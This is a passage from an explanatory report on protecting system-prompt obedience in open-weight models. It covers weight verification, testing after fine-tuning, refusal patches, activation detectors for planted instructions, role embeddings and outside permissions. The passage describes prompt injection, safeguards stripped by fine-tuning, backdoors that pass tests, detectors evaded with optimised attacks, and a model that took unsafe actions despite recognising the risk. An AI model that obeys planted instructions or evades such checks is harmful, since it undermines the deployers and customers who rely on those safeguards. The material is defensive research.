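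Suppose first that the garden-tool retailer runs the developer's original weights. Its customers can write any prompt but can't access the parameters, so they couldn't disable a small set of obedience heads even if one existed. Localization would mostly help the retailer, which could monitor or strengthen those heads. The retailer would still face the ordinary unreliability that even the best open-weight models showed in *IH-BENCHMARK*.

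The retailer may instead download a version that a stranger has fine-tuned for customer service. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that one skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and republish it for unskilled people to run. Localization matters most here, because the stranger could easily remove the system prompt's priority if it depended on only a few components. Even if those components matched the original's, the priority might not be intact, since a change elsewhere in the weights could override them.

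The retailer may also cause the damage itself by fine-tuning the model on its own chat logs. With a map of the relevant weights, it could choose which ones to freeze during training. But for refusal, freezing the critical weights protected the model only against small changes.

Finally, a recommended system prompt published with the weights can't restrain people who dislike its rules, because they can leave it out. This is true however localized system prompt control is, and would be true even if the model obeyed its prompt perfectly. Licence terms are not much stronger. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models served Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban in the licence. Under the *Frontier* framework, system prompts count among the protections of a model that its provider runs, but developers should judge open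 weights by what a well-resourced actor could get out of them.

A deployer that runs the model on its own server can protect itself in several ways, but none of them constrains someone else who runs a copy elsewhere. Only safeguards trained into the weights are copied with the model, and determined retraining has mostly defeated those.

### Checking that the weights are the published ones

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. A developer can sign the fingerprint, and *Sentry* (2025) explains that such a signature lets the recipient confirm that nobody tampered with the file on the way. If the fingerprints match, the retailer has the developer's weights, and it doesn't matter where in the weights obedience is located.

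But many people who run models on their own machines use a quantized copy instead of the developer's file. A quantized copy stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. A third party has usually made it, and its fingerprint can't match the original's. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories of such copies on Hugging Face in August 2026. Of these, 198 qualified for the study, and none recorded enough information for an outsider to repeat the conversion from the full-precision weights and get an identical file.

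In a trial on four repositories, Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the files in the most common 4-bit format from the published details alone. This failure reflects poor records and is not evidence of tampering. The usual file format has no field for the software environment used to make the copy, and small differences in how compilers handle rounding change the result. After supplying two missing details, Liu and Tsai recreated seven of eight quantized files exactly on one common type of processor and five of eight on another.

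Approximate comparison is a poor substitute for an exact match. Untampered copies differ slightly, and Liu and Tsai found that scattered changes to as many as 0.2% of the weights could go undetected among those differences. Their statistics also failed to detect a targeted change.

Checking only a sample of the weights has a similar weakness, and here localization works against the deployer. If a change touches $m$ of $N$ units and the deployer compares $k$ of them at random, the chance of missing the change is roughly

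$$P(\text{miss}) \approx \left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right)^m$$

The deployer would have to compare about 45% of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B to have a 95% chance of finding a change confined to 5 of them, but only 3% if the change were spread over 100 heads.

An exact match verifies only what was compared. A quantized file also contains the chat template, which inserts the role tags. If the check covers only the weights, the correct weights could still receive the system prompt in the wrong format. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that current checks leave out the software that runs the model, and that LoRA adapters must be measured separately.

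Verifying that weights match the original release can detect tampering. It can't assess a fine-tuned model, because those weights are supposed to differ from the originals. A signature on a third party's fine-tuned model shows who published it, but not whether the model still follows its system prompt.

### Testing after every change

The retailer can judge a fine-tuned model only by its behaviour, and the natural comparison is with the original model under the same system prompt. The retailer should test both versions on requests that conflict with its rule, requests that don't, and the same instructions combined in a single message. Ten questions about tax would be too few, because the retailer needs about 200 conflicting requests for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in obedience from 90% to 80% at the usual 5% significance level.

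Results on refusal suggest testing every fine-tuned model, not just one model from each recipe. In four of the 40 combinations of model and dataset that Cao and colleagues tried, some runs weakened refusal and others did not. Even a short training run can weaken refusal. In one set of runs that did so, compliance with harmful requests rose by 22 points over 200 training steps, and 9 of those points came in the first 25 steps.

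The retailer should also read some of the replies, because an automatic test of system prompt obedience could mistake a change of format for a loss of priority. *InstructReplay* (Shi and colleagues) reports a similar problem in models trained on short factual answers. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, the share of replies from which the grading software couldn't extract an answer rose from 6% to 45%, and those replies accounted for much of the drop in score.

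Testing works no matter who altered the weights or where the change is, so it is the most useful check on a model from a stranger. But tests cover only a sample of a model's behaviour, so a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off, could pass every test the retailer thinks of. Özcan and colleagues warn that standard evaluations often miss even accidental damage to safeguards. They also describe commercial scanners that check downloaded models for backdoors in the architecture and for code that attacks the host computer. Both are worth finding, but these scanners would miss a model that has merely stopped ranking its instructions.

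### Repairing a fine-tuned model

If the tests show a loss and the retailer can't afford to retrain the model, it might patch it instead. Han and Takahashi (2026) built such a patch for refusal in *Safety Direction Adapter*. They find a safety direction by comparing the original chat model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts, then make a small change to the weights that amplifies activations along that direction. The patch needs no training, and the same one fits every model fine-tuned from the same original.

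They tested it on public models that other people had altered. The table gives average scores from 0 to 100, and higher is better. "Safety" measures resistance to harmful requests, and "acceptance" is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that a model answers.

| Original model (altered versions tested) | Safety: original | Safety: altered | Safety: patched | Acceptance: original | Acceptance: altered | Acceptance: patched |
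|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B (8) | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.3 | 27.4 | 30.0 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B (4) | 64.0 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 46.4 | 26.3 | 24.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (4) | 64.6 | 66.0 | 67.2 | 35.1 | 31.3 | 26.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (4) | 55.0 | 52.7 | 58.3 | 44.6 | 41.1 | 33.5 |

The patch raised safety in all four groups and lowered acceptance in all four, so part of the safety gain may come from the models refusing more requests of every kind. Only two of the groups had lost any safety on average. In the smallest Llama group, one of the eight "altered" versions is the pre-trained model from before chat training, and excluding it reduces the group's average safety loss from 4.9 points to 3.1.

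Averages also hide failures. On a broader score that adds computer misuse and general ability, three of the eight small Llama models got worse with the patch, by 1.1 to 2.0 points. The labels are noisy as well. Three language models judged each reply, but all three agreed on only 22.4% of replies, and with a single judge the safety gain sometimes became a loss. Han and Takahashi advise deployers to measure a model with and without the patch before releasing it.

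None of this shows that the patch restores obedience to the system prompt. Every test used the same system prompt, which forbade harmful content, so the safety score partly reflects obedience to that rule. Without tests under other prompts, we can't tell how much of the score comes from that obedience and how much from the model's own tendency to refuse. A comparable patch for obedience would need a direction that carries the system prompt's priority across many kinds of rules, and the best candidate so far worked for four conflicts over format and style. V-Steer can reinforce a system prompt without changing the weights, but its published tests used models as released, not ones weakened by fine-tuning.

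The retailer can patch a model that someone else altered, but anyone who later obtains the patched weights can remove the patch. Han and Takahashi make no claim about attackers with access to the weights.

### Reading the activations for signs of an override

A deployer of an open-weight model can monitor its activations as well as its replies, whereas a company that rents a closed model sees only the replies. In principle, the deployer could use the activations to detect that a message is about to override the system prompt, and block the message before the model starts to reply.

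Five research groups have proposed internal signals that might serve this purpose. In October 2026, Gupta and Tembey's *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* compared them on two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. The models were given tasks such as summarising a document, and in 2,000 cases per model an attacker had planted instructions in the document. The table shows the AUC for distinguishing these attacks from 1,000 harmless inputs, separately for attacks the model followed and attacks it didn't.

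| Signal | Qwen: followed | Qwen: not followed | Gemma: followed | Gemma: not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention leaving the trusted task (Attention Tracker) | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Probe for exposure to an attack | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Planted text resembling system text | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Attack-related concepts (J-Lens) | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
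| Probe for clean or attacked input (PIShield) | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

PIShield and J-Lens look for an attack in the input, and both did better on attacks that failed, probably because blatant attacks are easy to recognise and to resist. The retailer cares more about attacks that succeed, and Attention Tracker did best on those. Gupta and Tembey also cite a study of turns where a probe had flagged a planted instruction to Qwen3-8B. In 47% of these turns, the model explicitly recognised the risk but still took an unsafe action.

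*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* found that shifts in attention did not predict whether a jailbreak would succeed, so the success of the attention signal here is a little surprising. Planted instructions may work differently from jailbreaks. But Gupta and Tembey concede that the successful attacks may have differed from the failed ones in wording, length or source, and the signal may have responded to those differences. Their system message said only that the model was a helpful assistant, and the user's message contained the trusted task. The comparison therefore covers conflicts between a user and a document, and nobody has yet repeated it for conflicts between a system prompt and a user.

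Wen and colleagues built a detector for their AcmeCorp assistant, whose rule resembles the retailer's. At the late layer where their patches worked best, the detector separated attacks from harmless questions with an AUC of 0.993, compared with 0.888 at the first layer and 0.709 for a separate program that read only the text. When they used the model's weights to optimise attacks against the detector, the share of attacks it caught fell from 100% to 48% at a false alarm rate of 5%. Anyone can download an open-weight model and practise such attacks on it. A 5% false alarm rate is also high for a shop, because 10,000 ordinary messages would set off about 500 alarms.

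A detector may need a new threshold after fine-tuning. In models whose refusal had weakened, Cao and colleagues' original harmfulness probes, with their old threshold, missed a median of 39% of harmful requests when applied just before the reply. When applied at the end of the request, they missed at most 3%. The scores just before the reply still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones almost perfectly, so a new threshold would have solved most of the problem.

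The retailer should therefore recalibrate any detector after each change to the weights. It can also recalibrate for someone else's version if it has labeled examples from that version, but it shouldn't assume that a signal found in the original model still means the same thing.

### Marking roles in the architecture

A detector checks messages for problems after they have been combined into one stream of tokens. Another approach is to keep the messages more distinct within that stream. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) traces the lack of separation to the embedding, the function that turns each token into its first vector. Trusted and untrusted tokens go through the same function, and the resulting vectors have no built-in marker of their source.

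Segment embeddings add such a record. The first vector of token $x_t$ becomes

$$E(x_t) = E_{\text{tok}}(x_t) + E_{\text{seg}}(h_t)$$

where $E_{\text{tok}}$ is the ordinary embedding, $h_t$ is the number of the token's role, and $E_{\text{seg}}$ is a learned vector for that role. The word "only" then starts out as a different vector in the retailer's prompt than in a customer's message. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025) extends the scheme with a second learned set of role vectors, intended to capture finer distinctions. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* adds role vectors to Llama-3.1-8B for its five ranks, starting from very small random values so that the model initially behaves almost as before. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) relies on tags alone but makes them more specific.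 It trains models to treat anything tagged as data as material to read, even if the text is phrased as a command.

Ye and colleagues found that the style of a text outweighed its tag. Role vectors could help with this weakness, because a customer can imitate the style of a system prompt but can't choose the vector that the software adds to the message. However, the vector only works if the model has learned to act on it, and more training can undo what the model learned.

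Segment embeddings also deliberately concentrate role information in a small part of the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, six role vectors hold about 25,000 of the model's 8 billion parameters. A deployer could compare a table this small with the original almost instantly, but damage to it might leave the model unable to tell the roles apart. Segment embeddings therefore offer no reliable protection against someone who can change the weights. A deployer also can't add them to a finished model without training it to use them.

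### Limits outside the model

The most reliable limits are those that the surrounding software enforces. Models often break a ban on calling tools when it is only in the system prompt, but they can't break it if the software gives them no tools to call. Similarly, a shop's AI assistant that can look up products and a customer's own orders, but has no access to the payment system, can't issue a refund no matter what the customer writes or how someone has altered the weights.

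These permissions should depend on who is logged in and what the task requires, not on role tags. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the software around coding agents can pass on outside text under a more trusted role, so even a model that ranks roles correctly may follow it.

Permissions can't limit which topics the model discusses, so the retailer needs a filter for that, often a second model that checks each question or reply. The filter will make mistakes, and might block a customer who asks about the sales tax on a lawnmower. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that anyone who holds the weights can trivially disable such filters, although they still prevent accidental misuse and deter unsophisticated attackers. That weakness mostly doesn't apply on the retailer's own server, because a stranger who altered the main model before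 the retailer downloaded it has no control over a filter the retailer adds later from another source. Permissions and separate filters therefore remain more reliable than any other measure when someone else has changed the weights, and they work the same way whether the main model's obedience to the system prompt is localized, diffuse or gone.

### What two frameworks ask, and the case for openness

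A deployer can do all this only after the developer decides what to release. Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels propose that the degree of openness depend on demonstrated safety (dated July 2025, posted online February 2026). Most models could remain open. If a model exceeds a safety threshold but is valuable to science, they suggest releasing it in stages, allowing only verified researchers to download it, or letting outsiders experiment with it without receiving the weights. They accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any form of open release.

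The *Frontier* framework of November 2026 comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models. It asks developers to simulate tampering before release and to set stricter thresholds than for closed models, because nobody can recall published weights. It then sorts models into three zones:

| Zone | Risk | Release |
|---|---|---|
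| Green | Broadly acceptable, even after others modify the model | Full release of the weights |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with further safeguards | Staged or restricted |
| Red | Crosses a line for unacceptable harm | Suspended |

Z.AI is partly writing rules for itself, and the framework cites the company's own staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice.

According to the *Frontier* framework, companies that adapt, host or deploy a model need their own internal oversight, since the developer's controls don't come with the weights. Under the EU's code of practice, a company that significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk becomes its provider. Fine-tuning on conversations about garden tools would hardly count as such a change. The *Frontier* framework leaves open who is responsible when someone modifies a released model for harmful purposes. It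 also notes that a model's use restrictions are often lost when people upload altered versions.

Both documents focus on severe harms such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, so a shop assistant that fills in a tax return falls far below their thresholds. But the *Frontier* framework asks developers to retest the affected parts of a model after any material change to its training or tools, and a deployer that fine-tunes a model has just as much reason to do so.

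The two documents also give reasons for making weights open. Organisations can keep sensitive data on their own premises, adapt models to languages that large developers neglect, and depend less on a few companies. Outsiders can check a developer's claims. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that direct evidence of the economic benefits is still limited, and they infer these benefits largely from studies of open-source software and open science.

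The experiments that trace system prompt control to layers, attention heads and directions all needed access to a model's internals, which open weights provide. A retailer that rents a closed model can test its replies, but can't verify its weights, read its activations or keep an old version running after the provider withdraws it. With open weights, the retailer can do all three, but has to install any safety fix itself.
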